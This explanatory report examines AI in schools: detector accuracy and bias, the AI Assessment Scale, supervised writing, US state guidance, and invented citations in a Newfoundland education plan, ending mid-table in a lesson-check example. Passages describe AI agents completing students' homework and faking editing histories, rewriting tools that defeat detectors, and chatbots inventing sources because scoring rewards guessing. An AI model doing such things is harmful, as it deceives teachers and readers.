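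A detector tuned to produce fewer false positives misses more AI writing. Nakajima and Mizuno had 23 versions of language models rewrite human-written abstracts and gave Pangram 400 rewrites from each. Pangram missed 6.5% of the rewrites from one model but 79.8% from another. Four free detectors missed more than two-thirds of the rewrites from every model.

Detectors can have particular trouble with text from new models. Nakajima and Mizuno also trained detectors on a company's older models and tested them on its next one. The detectors usually still caught at least 85% of the new model's text, but in two cases the share fell to 26.6% and 3.8%. Hao saw the same weakness with GRE essays, where detectors trained on one OpenAI model often worked on closely related models but struggled with two newer ones. A detector trained on all the models did well. A school that relies on last year's test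 results may not notice that its detector has stopped working.

Tools that rewrite AI text can also defeat detectors, so students who try to cheat may be less likely to be flagged than those who use AI openly. The fact that an essay wasn't flagged is therefore weak evidence that the student wrote it without AI.

Relying on a teacher's instinct instead also has problems. Isley and colleagues asked five admissions officers to judge 100 essays, half of which GPTZero had labelled as AI-written. When the officers thought an essay was probably AI-written, GPTZero agreed 67.8% of the time, compared with about 50% if they had guessed. A teacher who made accusations on this basis would often be wrong.

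### English learners and autistic writers

Newer studies suggest that detectors do not have to be biased against non-native writers. Jiang and other ETS researchers built detectors for GRE essays and reported nearly 100% accuracy. According to Schnell, the researchers found no evidence that the detectors disadvantaged non-native English writers. Hao cites this work in arguing that the Stanford result was not a good reason to ban detectors altogether.

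The ETS researchers had advantages schools lack. They knew the exam questions in advance and had a large collection of real answers to train on. They also tested their own detectors rather than those teachers can buy. Their study shows that a detector can be fair in a controlled exam, but it doesn't show that every commercial detector is fair to English learners doing homework.

Isley and colleagues provide better evidence about commercial products. They found that false positives were no more common among international applicants, or among applicants who had to take an English test. But these applicants were adults with university degrees, and probably wrote much better English than many English learners in schools.

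False positive rates can vary widely between detectors. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, tested 13 openly available detectors on academic manuscripts by non-native English writers. They had 135,389 manuscripts, each in two versions, before and after a professional editor corrected the English. For the manuscripts from before ChatGPT, the detectors' false positive rates ranged from 0.0% to 100%. Four detectors wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of the unedited manuscripts, while six flagged at least 88%.

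Human editing also changed the results, lowering one detector's false positive rate from 16.7% to 7.6% and raising another's from 19.9% to 27.3%. The author and the ideas stayed the same, so the detectors were reacting partly to the style of the English. Scores generally changed more for manuscripts that were edited more heavily.

Park and colleagues did not include native English writers for comparison, so they could not directly measure bias against non-native writers. They also used the detectors as released, without adjusting them for academic writing. Jeong works for Wordvice, the editing company that supplied the manuscripts. Even so, the results give schools good reason to ask which detector produced a score before interpreting it.

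Autistic students may face a similar problem, but the evidence is thinner. Some autistic writers have reported being falsely accused of using AI. To look for a wider pattern, Chambers and Kelley (2026), in *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, ran a detector on about 60,000 Reddit posts. It flagged 1.9% of posts from forums for autistic people and 1.5% of posts from general forums.

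The difference of four posts in every thousand persisted after Chambers and Kelley accounted for length and several features of style, and it grew slightly when they cut every post to 300 words. Perplexity does not seem to explain it, because the posts from the autism forums were, if anything, slightly less predictable.

Chambers and Kelley could not confirm who was autistic, and they used a detector that OpenAI released in 2019 to recognise text from GPT-2. Because of these important weaknesses, their result does not show how large the bias is today, but it is a reason to test current detectors on autistic students' work.

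### Human writing that AI has polished

Many students write an essay themselves and then ask AI to improve the wording. Karr and colleagues tested how detectors respond to such writing by giving 642 published abstracts to a Google language model. In one version of the test, they gave the model only the abstract and asked it to improve the prose. Pangram then flagged 64% of the older abstracts and 80% of those from 2023 to 2025, while GPTZero flagged 38% and 49%.

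*Response to “ChatGPT-polished scientific writing and artificial intelligence detection”* (Shue, Jairath and Hu, 2025) describes a similar result with letters to a dermatology journal. After AI had polished the letters to make them easier to read, detectors flagged 75% to 85% of them. The letter writers' first language made no difference.

Karr and colleagues' test doesn't quite support their description of these flags as a risk to honest students. They told the model to rewrite the prose and make at least some changes, which goes further than correcting grammar and which many teachers would not allow. They also used published abstracts, not school essays, so the percentages may be very different for a teenager's homework.

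The results still show that detectors do not give teachers all the information they want. A flag on a polished abstract can correctly indicate that AI changed the words, but not whether the ideas came from the student or whether the teacher had allowed this kind of help. An English learner who had permission to improve a draft with AI could be unfairly accused because of a technically correct flag.

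Flags on recent abstracts are harder to interpret because some may have been written with the help of AI. Pangram flagged 14.9% of the original abstracts from 2023 to 2025, and GPTZero flagged 8.9%, but nobody can say how many of these flags were mistakes. Pangram flagged 26.6% of the theology abstracts but only 2.1% of the chemistry abstracts. This could reflect different uses of AI in the two fields, different writing styles, or both.

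### Detectors in American schools

Detectors are common in American schools. In a 2025 survey reported by Fortune (2026), 43% of public school teachers in grades 6 to 12 (roughly ages 11 to 18) said they used them regularly, and another 27% had tried them. The figures appear to come from the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights nonprofit that published Laird, Dwyer and Quay-de la Vallee's *Hand in Hand* (2025). CDT surveyed 806 teachers in those grades between June and August 2025, according to K-12 Dive.

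Chambers and Kelley cite a 2024 survey in which two-thirds of American teachers said they used AI detectors regularly. Regular use may have fallen since then, or later surveys may have asked different questions.

Half of the students in a RAND survey worried about being falsely accused of using AI to cheat, and only 34% of teachers reported having a policy on AI and academic integrity (eSchool News, 2026). The survey covered more than 16,000 students, parents and school staff during the 2024–25 school year (Route Fifty, *State leaders can shape responsible AI use in schools, report finds*, 2025). In RAND's later survey, from December 2025, older students were more likely both to think that teachers checked their homework for AI and to fear an accusation (eSchool News, 2026).

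Far fewer students say they have actually been falsely accused. Chambers and Kelley cite a 2023 survey in which 10% of American teenagers said this had happened to them, with Black teenagers reporting it about twice as often as white and Latino teenagers. Some of those students may have been guilty, and others may have been suspected by a teacher who never used a detector. The difference between racial groups could come from how teachers respond to a detector's score as well as from the software.

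### What a flag can justify

Some companies that sell detectors advertise false positive rates below 1%, and the best recent tests on human writing support that claim. Turnitin told NPR that avoiding false accusations matters more than catching every AI-written essay. According to Chambers and Kelley, Turnitin reported after the Stanford study that, in its own test, its false positive rate was significantly different for non-native writers only on texts of under 300 words.

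Detectors also save time. The school district in Broward County, Florida, knows that Turnitin makes mistakes but keeps using it because it lets teachers quickly scan work for suspected AI use, according to Michigan Public (2025). Hao compares detectors to cars, since society responds to accidents by making cars safer instead of banning them.

Critics reply that students suffer when a detector is wrong. Liang and colleagues strongly cautioned against using detectors in education, especially for non-native writers. Karr and colleagues would allow them only as part of a review that also includes drafts, editing history and the student's own explanation. The companies largely agree with the critics on this point, and Turnitin warns teachers on its website not to treat its AI score as the only grounds for punishing a student.

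The evidence supports that advice, even for the best detectors. Their very low false positive rates come mostly from tests on academic abstracts and adults' application essays, and none of the 2026 tests used ordinary schoolwork. A flag from one of these products on a long essay may be good evidence that AI produced some of the wording, while a flag from an unknown free website may be almost no evidence. Neither result shows what the student asked the AI to do.

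A flag can justify checking the sources, asking for drafts and notes, and having the student explain the argument and how they wrote the work. In Hingham, such checks turned up pasted text and invented books, which were much better grounds for a penalty than Turnitin's flag. If the checks find nothing and the student denies using AI, a high score alone does not justify a zero.

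## The AI Assessment Scale and the return to supervised work

In the Hingham case, the two sides disagreed about which uses of AI the teacher, Susan Petrie, had allowed. The AI Assessment Scale is a popular attempt to settle such questions before students start work. A teacher gives each assignment one of five levels, from no AI to open experimentation, and explains to students what the level means.

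The scale began as a 2023 blog post, *The AI Assessment Scale*, by Leon Furze, an Australian consultant who had taught English for 15 years. He wanted to help teachers decide how much AI to involve in an assessment. Mike Perkins and Jason MacVaugh of British University Vietnam and Jasper Roe of James Cook University Singapore helped him adapt it later that year, and they revised it in 2024. *Structuring Transparency* (2026), a paper on how university students should declare their use of AI, describes it as the most prominent framework of its kind, with translations into more than thirty languages.

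### The five levels

The scale's current wording comes from *The AIAS 2024* (Perkins, Furze and colleagues, 2024). *The AI Assessment Scale Revisited* (Perkins, Roe and Furze, 2024) reprints the first full version and explains the changes.

| Level | What students may do now | What the first full version allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No AI | Use no AI, in a controlled environment | Use no AI, with no mention of a controlled environment |
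| 2. AI Planning | Use AI for brainstorming, outlining and early research, then show how they developed the ideas | Use AI for ideas and structure, with no AI content in the final work |
| 3. AI Collaboration | Use AI to draft, refine and evaluate, as long as they judge and change what it produces | Use AI to edit their own writing, with the original in an appendix |
| 4. Full AI | Use AI for any part of the task while directing it themselves | Use AI for specified parts, then cite and discuss the results |
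| 5. AI Exploration | Use AI creatively, perhaps designing the task with the teacher | Use AI throughout without identifying which content it generated |

Level 3 changed the most. Originally, students could have AI polish an essay if they attached their own version, but teachers could not reliably tell whether the student had written that version, because a chatbot can produce a rough draft as easily as a finished essay. Perkins and colleagues therefore dropped the requirement and accepted that AI might draft some of the text.

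They also dropped the traffic-light colours, which ran from red for no AI to green for full AI. Red made a handwritten test look like a punishment, and green made heavy AI use look like success. The colours also implied that a teacher could stop students from using AI at home.

To see how the levels differ, suppose a class of 15-year-olds has to write an essay on whether Lady Macbeth is to blame for King Duncan's murder. At Level 1, they write it by hand in the classroom, with a copy of the play and no devices.

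At Level 2, students may ask a chatbot for arguments on both sides and a possible outline. The teacher collects and marks their plans, in which they explain what suggestions they rejected and why. Without the plans, the teacher would have little evidence that students had developed the ideas themselves.

At Level 3, a student may have a chatbot draft a paragraph on one of Lady Macbeth's speeches. The student then checks the quotations against the play, cuts weak points and rewrites the rest. If the final essay contains an invented quotation, the student loses marks.

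Level 4 allows the chatbot to write the whole essay. The teacher then marks how well the student directed the chatbot, perhaps using a commentary in which the student defends the argument and points out the chatbot's errors.

At Level 5, the class might replace the essay with a chatbot that plays Lady Macbeth on trial, and test whether its answers fit the play. Perkins and colleagues think this level mostly suits advanced university work, but they also mention the extended projects that some students complete at the end of secondary school.

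Schools often rewrite the scale. In Virginia, Arlington Public Schools' *APS Acceptable Levels of AI Use* (2025) adds classroom examples and a reminder to check with a teacher before using even approved tools. In another American district, Bethlehem Schools' *AI Usage Scale DETAIL* (2026) renames the first level "AI Free" and numbers it zero. Teachers there start by deciding which thinking students must do for themselves.

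### Evidence from one university

The main figures on the scale's effects come from its designers' study of a university. *The AI Assessment Scale (AIAS) in action* (Furze, Perkins and colleagues, 2024) describes the scale's introduction at British University Vietnam, a private university with about 2,500 students, most of whom speak English as a second language. The university banned AI in written work in January 2023 and replaced the ban with the first full version of the scale that October.

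| Semester starting | Policy | Assignments submitted | AI misconduct cases | Cases per 1,000 assignments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | Ban | 1,722 | 112 | 65.0 |
| April 2023 | Ban | 5,255 | 86 | 16.4 |
| July 2023 | Ban | 1,576 | 4 | 2.5 |
| October 2023 | Scale | 3,996 | 0 | 0.0 |
| January 2024 | Scale | 4,159 | 4 | 1.0 |

Almost all of the fall happened before the scale took effect. Furze and colleagues think students had become more aware of the penalties, and some may also have become better at hiding AI use.

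The university also changed what it counted as misconduct. Level 3 became the normal starting point for take-home work, so students could do things that the ban had forbidden. Lecturers who saw misuse could lower the mark without reporting a case. Both changes would have reduced the number of cases even if students had behaved as before. Furze and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that without a control group it would be speculative to credit the scale alone. Perkins and colleagues were less careful when they later cited the same pilot as a demonstration that the scale reduces misconduct.

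Average marks were 5.9% higher in the October 2023 semester than a year earlier, and the pass rate rose by 33.3%. Furze and colleagues suggest that AI helped students express ideas they had struggled to put into English. It may also have supplied some of the ideas. Higher marks are poor evidence that students learned more when they were allowed to use AI for the work.

### Rules that students can ignore

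The main objection to the scale is that teachers cannot enforce its levels on work that students do at home. *Talk is cheap* (Corbin, Dawson and Liu, 2025) distinguishes between "discursive" changes to an assessment, which consist only of instructions that students are free to ignore, and "structural" changes, which alter the task itself.

Writing "Level 2: planning only" at the top of a take-home *Macbeth* essay is a discursive change. It changes only the instructions, so a student can ask the chatbot for a plan, then have it write the essay too and hand that in. Letting students plan at home with a chatbot and then write in class from one page of notes is a structural change, because they have to write the essay themselves.

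Corbin and colleagues argue that labels create an "enforcement illusion". Drivers stop at a red light partly because they might hit another car or get a fine, while a student who ignores a coloured label at home will probably face no consequence. Labels can also disadvantage honest students, because a student who stops using AI after the plan may well get a lower mark than one who hands in a polished chatbot essay.

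Liu's university, Sydney, divides assessments into two "lanes". Staff supervise assessments in the first to make sure students have learned the material, and assume that students will use AI in the second. According to Perkins and colleagues, Liu and his colleague Bridgeman see no "viable middle ground" between the two, but most of the scale's levels lie there.

The scale's designers concede much of this. *Updating the AI Assessment Scale* (Furze, 2024) called the distinctions between the old Levels 2 to 5 "somewhat arbitrary" because a teacher who permits any AI use effectively permits all of it. *How I use the AI Assessment Scale* (Furze, 2025) added that the scale will not stop students from cheating. Only Level 1 can be secure, and Furze considers it unfair and unrealistic to set every assessment at that level.

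Perkins and colleagues defend the AI Assessment Scale (AIAS) as a tool for designing assignments and discussing AI with students. They think teachers who are still getting used to AI need more detailed help than a two-lane approach provides. Furze (2025), in *How (not) to use the AIAS*, advises teachers to choose a level and then change the instructions, the evidence they collect and the marking criteria to match. He also recommends building up evidence of a student's ability over time instead of relying on one high-stakes task.

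A teacher who follows this advice does change the task. The marked plan in the *Macbeth* example gives students a reason to do some of the thinking themselves, although a chatbot could write the plan too. But the current scale still has lines such as "You may use AI for planning", which students and teachers will naturally read as rules.

Bassett (2026), in *Blinded by the (traffic) lights*, complains that defenders of these scales dismiss criticism as misinterpretation and never commit to a fixed claim about what the scales do. The complaint is partly justified. Furze and colleagues presented the fall in misconduct at the Vietnamese university as a sign of success, but Furze now says the scale was never a way to prevent cheating.

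The levels still help students who want to follow the rules. A clear level on Petrie's assignment sheet could have prevented the argument over what she had allowed, though it would not have stopped her student from pasting in the script.

### Agents that do the homework

Students who used a chatbot to cheat on online homework once had to copy each question into the chatbot and each answer back. An AI agent, a program that carries out a series of steps on its own, can remove the need for this copying. In a browser with a built-in agent, the student asks for the assignment to be done, and the agent reads the page, selects answers, types text and submits the work. Northeastern University's *Assessment in an AI-Ubiquitous World* gives the example of Comet, an AI browser, completing work without any student involvement in Canvas, a platform where teachers set and collect assignments.

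AI agents make it harder to trust homework that used to be tedious to fake, such as weekly quizzes and discussion posts. Canvas might record that a student logged in at 7 p.m., spent 25 minutes on a quiz and scored 90%, even though an agent did all of this while the student was at football practice.

Agents could also make editing history less useful as evidence. The pasted blocks in the Hingham script stood out, but an agent that typed an essay into a document sentence by sentence might leave a more convincing editing history. Before browsers with such agents were widely available, Perkins and colleagues warned that determined students could get around software that tracks how they write.

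Many students use much simpler methods. In Chalkbeat's *As students use AI to cheat, state guidelines offer teachers little help* (2026), Paige Wyatt, a former high school English teacher, described students who copied Google's AI summaries straight into their work. Others used QuillBot, a rewriting tool, to make AI text sound more like a student's.

### Writing in class

Schools can supervise work more easily than universities can. *Beyond Scales* (Furze, 2026) quotes the Australian researcher Jason Lodge, who points out that schoolteachers have small classes and spend a lot of time with their students. A teacher who watches 25 students write every week will often recognise their work, while a lecturer with 300 students probably won't.

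Some teachers have responded to AI by moving graded work into class and going back to pencil and paper. The idea had considerable support early on. Igbonoba (2025), in *‘We Need to Reimagine What We Can Do’*, cites a 2023 survey about AI tools that can solve maths problems, in which 43% of American teachers, principals and district leaders said students should work through problems in class on paper. Another 37% wanted students to explain their solutions aloud, and 34% wanted them to learn to use AI in maths assignments. (Respondents could evidently choose more than one answer.)

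In-class writing uses up teaching time, and teachers have to read handwritten essays. If a class meets four times a week and writes one essay every three weeks, writing it in class takes one of every 12 lessons, or two if students also revise it there.

Supervision gives a teacher good evidence of who wrote the essay, but one timed essay is a less reliable measure of how well the student can write. It favours students who think and write quickly, and leaves little time for research or redrafting. Several short pieces over a term would assess students more fairly, but would take more lessons.

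A ban on devices can also exclude students with disabilities, who may depend on software to read or write. Perkins and colleagues suggest giving them a basic writing tablet with a keyboard, or a scribe. This doesn't solve every problem, because companies are building AI into assistive technology. Furze describes a warning from Sue Sharpe of Deakin University that students who get permission to use technology may be accused of playing the system.

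Furze worries that some schools have used Sydney's two-lane approach to justify more high-stakes exams. Supervised work can also be low-stakes. For example, a teacher could ask for one paragraph in class every Friday, mainly to see what each student can do alone.

Students may be able to use AI even in a supervised classroom. Furze cites research by Corbin, Sharpe and Dawson on AI glasses and other wearable devices, which can give students help that a teacher cannot easily see.

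### Asking students to explain their work

A student who submits an essay on *Macbeth* without having read the play will struggle to explain contradictions in it. Christopher Harris, who directs a school library system in western New York, told Chalkbeat that students could complete oral assignments or explain how they responded to feedback on a project. British University Vietnam also discussed suspected work with students before its misconduct panels reduced any marks.

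Questioning every student takes a lot of time. At ten minutes each, a teacher with 120 students would need 20 hours, not counting preparation or notes. Questioning only five students from each class of 30 would take 50 minutes per class. If the teacher picked those students at random and announced the policy in advance, the others would also have a reason to understand what they handed in.

Oral marks can be less consistent than written ones. One student may get a harder question than another, or freeze, or benefit from a teacher's high expectations. Using the same questions for everyone is fairer, but students who go later may hear them from friends. A recording would let a second teacher check the mark, but checking takes more time.

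Oral questioning can help a student with dyslexia who has good ideas but writes slowly. It can be much harder for a student with a stammer or severe anxiety, or for an English learner who needs time to find the right words. A teacher could give these students the questions in advance or let them answer in writing under supervision.

### Collecting drafts and notes

Process evidence came up in Hingham because a teacher was already suspicious, but teachers can also make it a normal part of an assignment. Ana Sepulveda, who teaches sixth-grade maths in Dallas, sets online lessons but has her students show their work in a journal, which counts as a project grade. She told Igbonoba that the journal shows her how much effort students make from day to day.

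In *Group-Differentiated Discourse on Generative AI in High School Education*, Gaba and De Cristofaro (2026) argue that assessing the process is fairer than relying on detectors. They analysed 3,789 Reddit posts from December 2022 to December 2024 and found that posts about detectors were more likely than others to express emotions such as fear and anger. The difference was larger in student communities than among teachers, although the student communities supplied only 204 of the posts. This is evidence that detectors upset people, but they did not test whether drafts or journals are better than detectors at showing who wrote an essay.

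Spending three minutes on each of 120 journals takes six hours, so a teacher would probably read most of them quickly or check only a sample. The records can also mislead. A student who thinks for an hour and then writes the essay in one go leaves little evidence of the work, while a student who cheats can ask a chatbot for notes, an outline and two clumsy drafts. Perkins and colleagues add that demands for proof of authorship can favour students who have better AI tools or know how to make AI-assisted work look independent.

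Process evidence is easier to adapt for students with disabilities than a handwritten test, since the students can keep their usual software and work at their own pace. It is more convincing when a teacher combines it with a short conversation, because a student who really rejected an argument in her second draft can usually explain what was wrong with it.

These changes will take time. Carrigan (2026), writing about universities, has some sympathy with Corbin and colleagues but fears that trust in qualifications could collapse before institutions with few resources can redesign their assessments.

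Coursework for national qualifications raises the same problem with higher stakes. Scottish students taking English submit a portfolio of writing produced outside the exam. Qualifications Scotland (2026), the national exam body, has made initial changes to how it assesses these portfolios and reviewed their impact. It has also studied how the rest of the UK and other countries handle AI in writing assessment. An outside examiner who has never met a student can't easily tell when an essay is unlike the student's other work, so this kind of coursework depends heavily on the class teacher.

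### What American states tell teachers

American teachers get little official help in choosing between these methods. Chalkbeat reviewed state guidance in September 2026 and found that the District of Columbia and at least 37 states had published recommendations on AI in schools. These ranged from short web pages to a 400-page document in Illinois, but often had only a page or a few paragraphs on academic integrity. States gave more space to AI literacy and to ways teachers could save time with AI.

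At least 13 states have also passed laws on AI in education. Most of these laws leave the difficult decisions to state agencies or school districts by directing them to write guidance.

More than a third of states warn schools not to rely solely on AI detectors. Many of these states offer little except an acceptable use policy, which sets out what students may and may not do with AI. California adds a list of questions for districts to consider when writing their own rules. West Virginia forbids students to use generative AI on assignments without approval, according to The American Prospect (2025). Ohio provides sample agreements between students and teachers. These are all discursive measures in Corbin and colleagues' sense. They may make the rules clearer, but they do not give teachers a way to find out who followed them.

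Justin Reich, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Chalkbeat that guidance is thin because nobody knows which policies prevent cheating. "Like we're just making stuff up," he said. States therefore have good reason to avoid detailed promises about what works, but they could still explain practical matters, such as how much lesson time supervised writing takes or how to adapt it for a student who cannot write by hand.

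Most of the ten largest school districts have written more specific policies on cheating with AI or are working on them, and half explicitly discourage using AI detectors.

Smaller districts face the same difficulty. In Manassas, Virginia, school board member Sara Brescia proposed adding AI misuse to the student code of conduct. The proposal would have required students to get a teacher's permission to use AI and to cite it, with penalties up to expulsion. The board rejected it in late July 2026. One member, Lisa Stevens, worried that it would create more work for teachers without giving them tools to identify AI-generated text.

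Brescia doubted the value of such tools and objected that the existing code "says nothing" about AI. As in Hingham, a general ban on plagiarism may be enough to justify a low grade or a detention, but a teacher would still have to establish what the student had done.

Wyatt had tried to do that by paying for detection software herself. She left teaching in 2025, partly because of AI, and told Chalkbeat that she might return if administrators gave teachers more help with misconduct.

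## Invented sources in a Canadian education report, and how accurate classroom AI is

Two invented books helped staff in Hingham recognise that AI had supplied text for a student's history project. In September 2025, journalists found the same kind of error in the Education Accord, a ten-year education plan for the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador. The plan cited at least 15 works that do not exist.

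The provincial government had commissioned the plan from Anne Burke and Karen Goodnough, education professors at the province's Memorial University. It took 18 months, cost more than $755,000 and ran to 418 pages. The Government of Newfoundland and Labrador's *Education Accord NL Available to the Public* (2025) announced its release on 28 August, with 110 "calls to transformation". One was for the province to teach students and educators about AI, including its ethics and responsible use.

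### How the false citations came to light

The public broadcaster CBC published the story on 12 September. Price (2025), in *Canada*, quotes its main findings. The 15 or more false citations were to journal articles and other documents, and one was to *Schoolyard Games*, supposedly a 2008 film from the National Film Board. A board spokesperson said there was no such film. The exact citation appears in a University of Victoria style guide, as a made-up example of how to cite a film. The guide's first page warns that many of its citations are fictitious.

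Aaron Tucker, a Memorial University academic who studies the history of AI in Canada, noticed that some of the plan's references were false, according to Plagiarism Today's *Education Plan Cites Nonexistent Sources* (2025). Memorial University's *HSS Highlights* (2025) names Tucker, the geographer Josh Lepawsky and the political scientist Sarah Martin as the staff who thought AI might have produced them. Lepawsky was already a critic of the plan, having resigned from its advisory board in January over what he called a "deeply flawed process", but anyone could check the references in a library catalogue without relying on his word.

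The film is weaker evidence of AI use than it looks. A language model trained on the style guide could have reproduced the entry, but a person could also have pasted in the guide's template and forgotten to replace it. That mistake would explain the invented journal articles only if they also came from templates.

### What the authors and the government said about AI

Bernard Davis, the education minister, answered "Absolutely not" when asked on the day of CBC's story whether AI had played a part, according to the local radio station VOCM (2025). He called it preposterous to think someone had asked AI to write an entire education accord with 450 citations. But he also said he did not yet know how the errors had happened, which makes his firm denial hard to believe.

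The false citations also didn't show that a chatbot had written the plan, which was the claim Davis was answering. Somebody could have written every sentence and then asked a chatbot to find references for a few of them or tidy up the bibliography.

Burke and Goodnough said in a joint statement that they had written the plan themselves, with contributions from committees and the public. On 15 September, they told CBC, "We don't know where the errors were made," but said they could only assume the errors had appeared after they handed the plan to the government. The Independent's *PCs ‘not prioritizing’ review of AI policies following Education Accord scandal* reported their account and Tucker's caution that he could not say for certain that AI was involved.

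The official position changed after a new government took office that autumn. On 29 November, the education department told a reporter that the inaccurate citations "generated by AI" were unacceptable. In *PCs suggest A.I. errors in Education Accord originated within government*, the Independent interpreted this as a hint that the government was at fault, partly because the department promised stricter review of AI "within government". In the quoted passages, the department blamed AI but did not identify who used it, which tool they used or when. The new ministers were also describing a failure that happened under their political opponents.

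In March 2026, The Canadian Press' *Newfoundland and Labrador overhauls procurement after report errors thought to be AI* (2026) still described the citations as "thought to be" the work of AI. That wording is fair because, although AI is the most likely explanation and the department has accepted it, nobody has published a record of the prompt, the tool or the person responsible.

Disclosing any use of AI would have settled much of this. Janna Rosales, who researches technology and ethics at Memorial University, told The Independent that an AI policy should require authors to state whether they used AI to collect references, proofread or summarise. The province already had a policy on responsible AI use for its public servants, and a minister said in May 2025 that training for all of them was under way.

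### What the government corrected

Davis expected to have the errors fixed by the end of the first day. Instead, the government took the plan offline. In October, the department said it would finish a corrected version within weeks, and in November it postponed publication to the new year. By then it had hired Brack and Brine, a research and editing firm, to check every reference.

Davis stressed that the 15 false citations were only about 3% of the total and had not affected the recommendations. Paul Dinn, then an opposition politician and later education minister himself, asked whether the government would merely delete the citations or also review the passages that relied on them. James LeBlanc, a physicist at Memorial who went through the plan after reading CBC's story, found that some of its key statements were each supported by only one reference, which was false. A count of bad citations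 doesn't measure this damage, because a false reference changes little when nine others support the same point but leaves the point unsupported when it is the only one.

A reference can also be real but not support the sentence it follows. Plagiarism Today therefore called for an independent check of the whole document, including whether it cited the real sources accurately.

None of this shows that the recommendations were bad. The head of the province's autism society, which took part in the consultations, still thought the plan had a "very solid core message". But the province's teachers' association (NLTA, 2025) pointed out that teachers had contributed to the plan too, and that it was supposed to guide their schools for a decade.

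A second case in the province left less doubt about AI's role. In November 2025, The Independent found at least four citations to nonexistent sources in a $1.6 million health care staffing plan by the consultancy Deloitte. *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* (Paoli, 2025) noted that some of the fake studies carried the names of real researchers. Deloitte said it had not used AI to write the plan, but had used it "to support a small number of research citations". It corrected the citations and stood by its recommendations.

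The province then changed its contracts. From December 2025, companies bidding for government work had to declare how they intended to use AI, and the province can audit that use, according to The Independent's *Province updated public procurement process days after Deloitte AI scandal exposed*. These rules would have covered Deloitte, but not an official who added references to the Education Accord after its authors had submitted it, if that is what happened.

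### Why a language model invents a source

Suppose someone has written that outdoor play helps children concentrate, and asks a chatbot for a Canadian study to cite. If the chatbot does not search the web, it cannot look one up. Its language model writes the reference as it writes everything else, by adding one likely piece of text after another.

An invented citation might begin with a surname that often appears in writing about children's play, followed by a year, perhaps 2014. The title will probably contain "outdoor play" and "attention", because the request was about those things. The name of a real Canadian education journal fits well next, and a volume number and page range complete the citation. Each piece plausibly follows the ones before it, but nothing in the model's process requires them all to belong to the same article.

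Models usually cite famous works correctly. The same reference appears thousands of times in the training data, so the correct next piece of text is far more likely than any other. An article that only a few web pages mention has much less influence on the model, which can easily blend it with similar ones. This is also how a real researcher's name can end up on a study that the researcher never wrote. The false reference is convincing because the researcher does work in that field and the journal does publish such articles.

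Small errors also add up, because a typical reference has six parts (author, year, title, journal, volume and pages). If a model got each part right 90% of the time, and the errors were independent, all six would be right in only about 53% of references (0.9⁶). A wrong title is more serious than a wrong page number because it may mean that the article doesn't exist.

A model could avoid the problem by answering "I don't know" when it can't identify a suitable study, but some ways of training and testing models discourage this. If a test gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, which is more than "I don't know" earns. If the test also deducted a point for each wrong answer, the same guess would lose 0.8 points on average, and "I don't know" would score higher.

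### What web search changes

Many chatbots can now search the web before they answer. The software sends a query to a search engine and adds text from some of the results to the user's request. The model then writes an answer based on that text, with links. This makes invented sources much less likely, because the model can copy a real title from a page instead of composing one. Teachers can also follow the links to check the sources.

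The search can still turn up a misleading page. A search for films about playgrounds might well find the University of Victoria's style guide, which includes *Schoolyard Games*, a film that does not exist. The link would work, but a reader who hadn't seen the warning on the guide's first page could take the film for a real one.

Some of the pages that chatbots cite are AI-written. Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions about politics, health and the environment. They ran the text of the cited pages through Pangram, a commercial detector that did well in recent tests. Pangram classed about 16% of the pages as AI-generated. The share was highest for questions about the environment, which many students research for school.

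The 16% measures AI writing, not errors. AI-written pages can be accurate, as Allaham and Diakopoulos acknowledge, and people also make mistakes. Pangram misses some AI writing, so the true share could be higher. The questions were general and relevant to the United States, so a teacher asking about a set novel or a local river might get a quite different mix of pages.

The figure does undermine the habit of treating a second source as confirmation. If a chatbot makes a false statement and cites a page that another chatbot wrote, the two may match only because both models learned the same mistake. Allaham and Diakopoulos also cite research showing that reputable news sites are more likely than misinformation sites to block the programs that gather pages for AI companies. Some of the best pages may therefore be missing from the search.

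A chatbot with web search may also answer without using it. Allaham and Diakopoulos describe studies from 2023 to 2025 in which search tools relied on what the model had already learned, produced links that did not work, or answered questions they should have declined. Those studies tested older versions, so they are better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it happens now.

### Which errors matter in a classroom

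Maths errors used to be an obvious danger. In an experiment at a Turkish high school, GPT-4 gave students many wrong answers to maths problems. Current models can solve problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, so they are unlikely to get the arithmetic wrong in a worksheet on fractions. The worksheet could still be much too hard or use a method the class has not learned.

A model that is good at mathematics may still get local curriculum details wrong if it never learned them. Newfoundland and Labrador has only about half a million people, and far more has been written about what students learn in Ontario or California. If a teacher there asks for a lesson that matches the province's requirements for 13-year-olds, a model may fill the gaps with another province's requirements, or with an old version that is still online. The lesson would look normal. The obvious remedy is to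 give the chatbot the current curriculum document, which takes a minute if the teacher has the file.

Judgements about students are harder to check because there is no document to compare them with. Tucker told The Independent that AI has a long history of racial and gender bias. A teacher who asks a chatbot to comment on each student's behaviour sees one comment per student, and each may seem reasonable, so bias would show only in a comparison. A tester could write one description of a disruptive student, change only the name, and request the comment 50 times for each name, because answers vary between attempts. If students with one kind of name regularly got harsher advice, the name must have caused it.

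Automated marking can go wrong in the same way, and one mistake can affect far more students than a tired teacher misreading one student's answer. If the software's answer key is wrong, all 120 students in a year can lose a mark. Re-marking ten randomly chosen papers by hand would probably reveal such an error, because it would be in most of them.

The same check could easily miss unfair marks for a small group. If five of the 120 students are English learners, a random sample of ten papers has a 64% chance of including none of theirs. A teacher worried about English learners therefore has to pick out their papers deliberately, and preferably mark them before seeing the software's scores.

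Current products make these mistakes at different rates depending on the model, the subject and the students, and companies replace their models several times a year. A school choosing a product should ask for results on the version it will use and for what the testers counted as an error. "95% accurate" could mean that 95% of statements were true or that 95% of lesson plans contained no false statement. If each plan has 20 statements and errors are independent, 95% accuracy per statement would leave about 36% of plans free of mistakes.

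### Checking one lesson plan

In a made-up example, a teacher in Newfoundland asks a chatbot for a lesson on how Newfoundland joined Canada, with a short reading list and a worksheet. The plan looks good, and she checks the eight claims that matter most. The times are rough guesses for someone who knows the subject fairly well.

| Claim in the plan | What she finds | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Newfoundland joined Canada on 31 March 1949 | Correct | 1 |
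| Voters decided the question in a single referendum | Wrong: there were two in 1948, because no option won a majority in the first | 3 |
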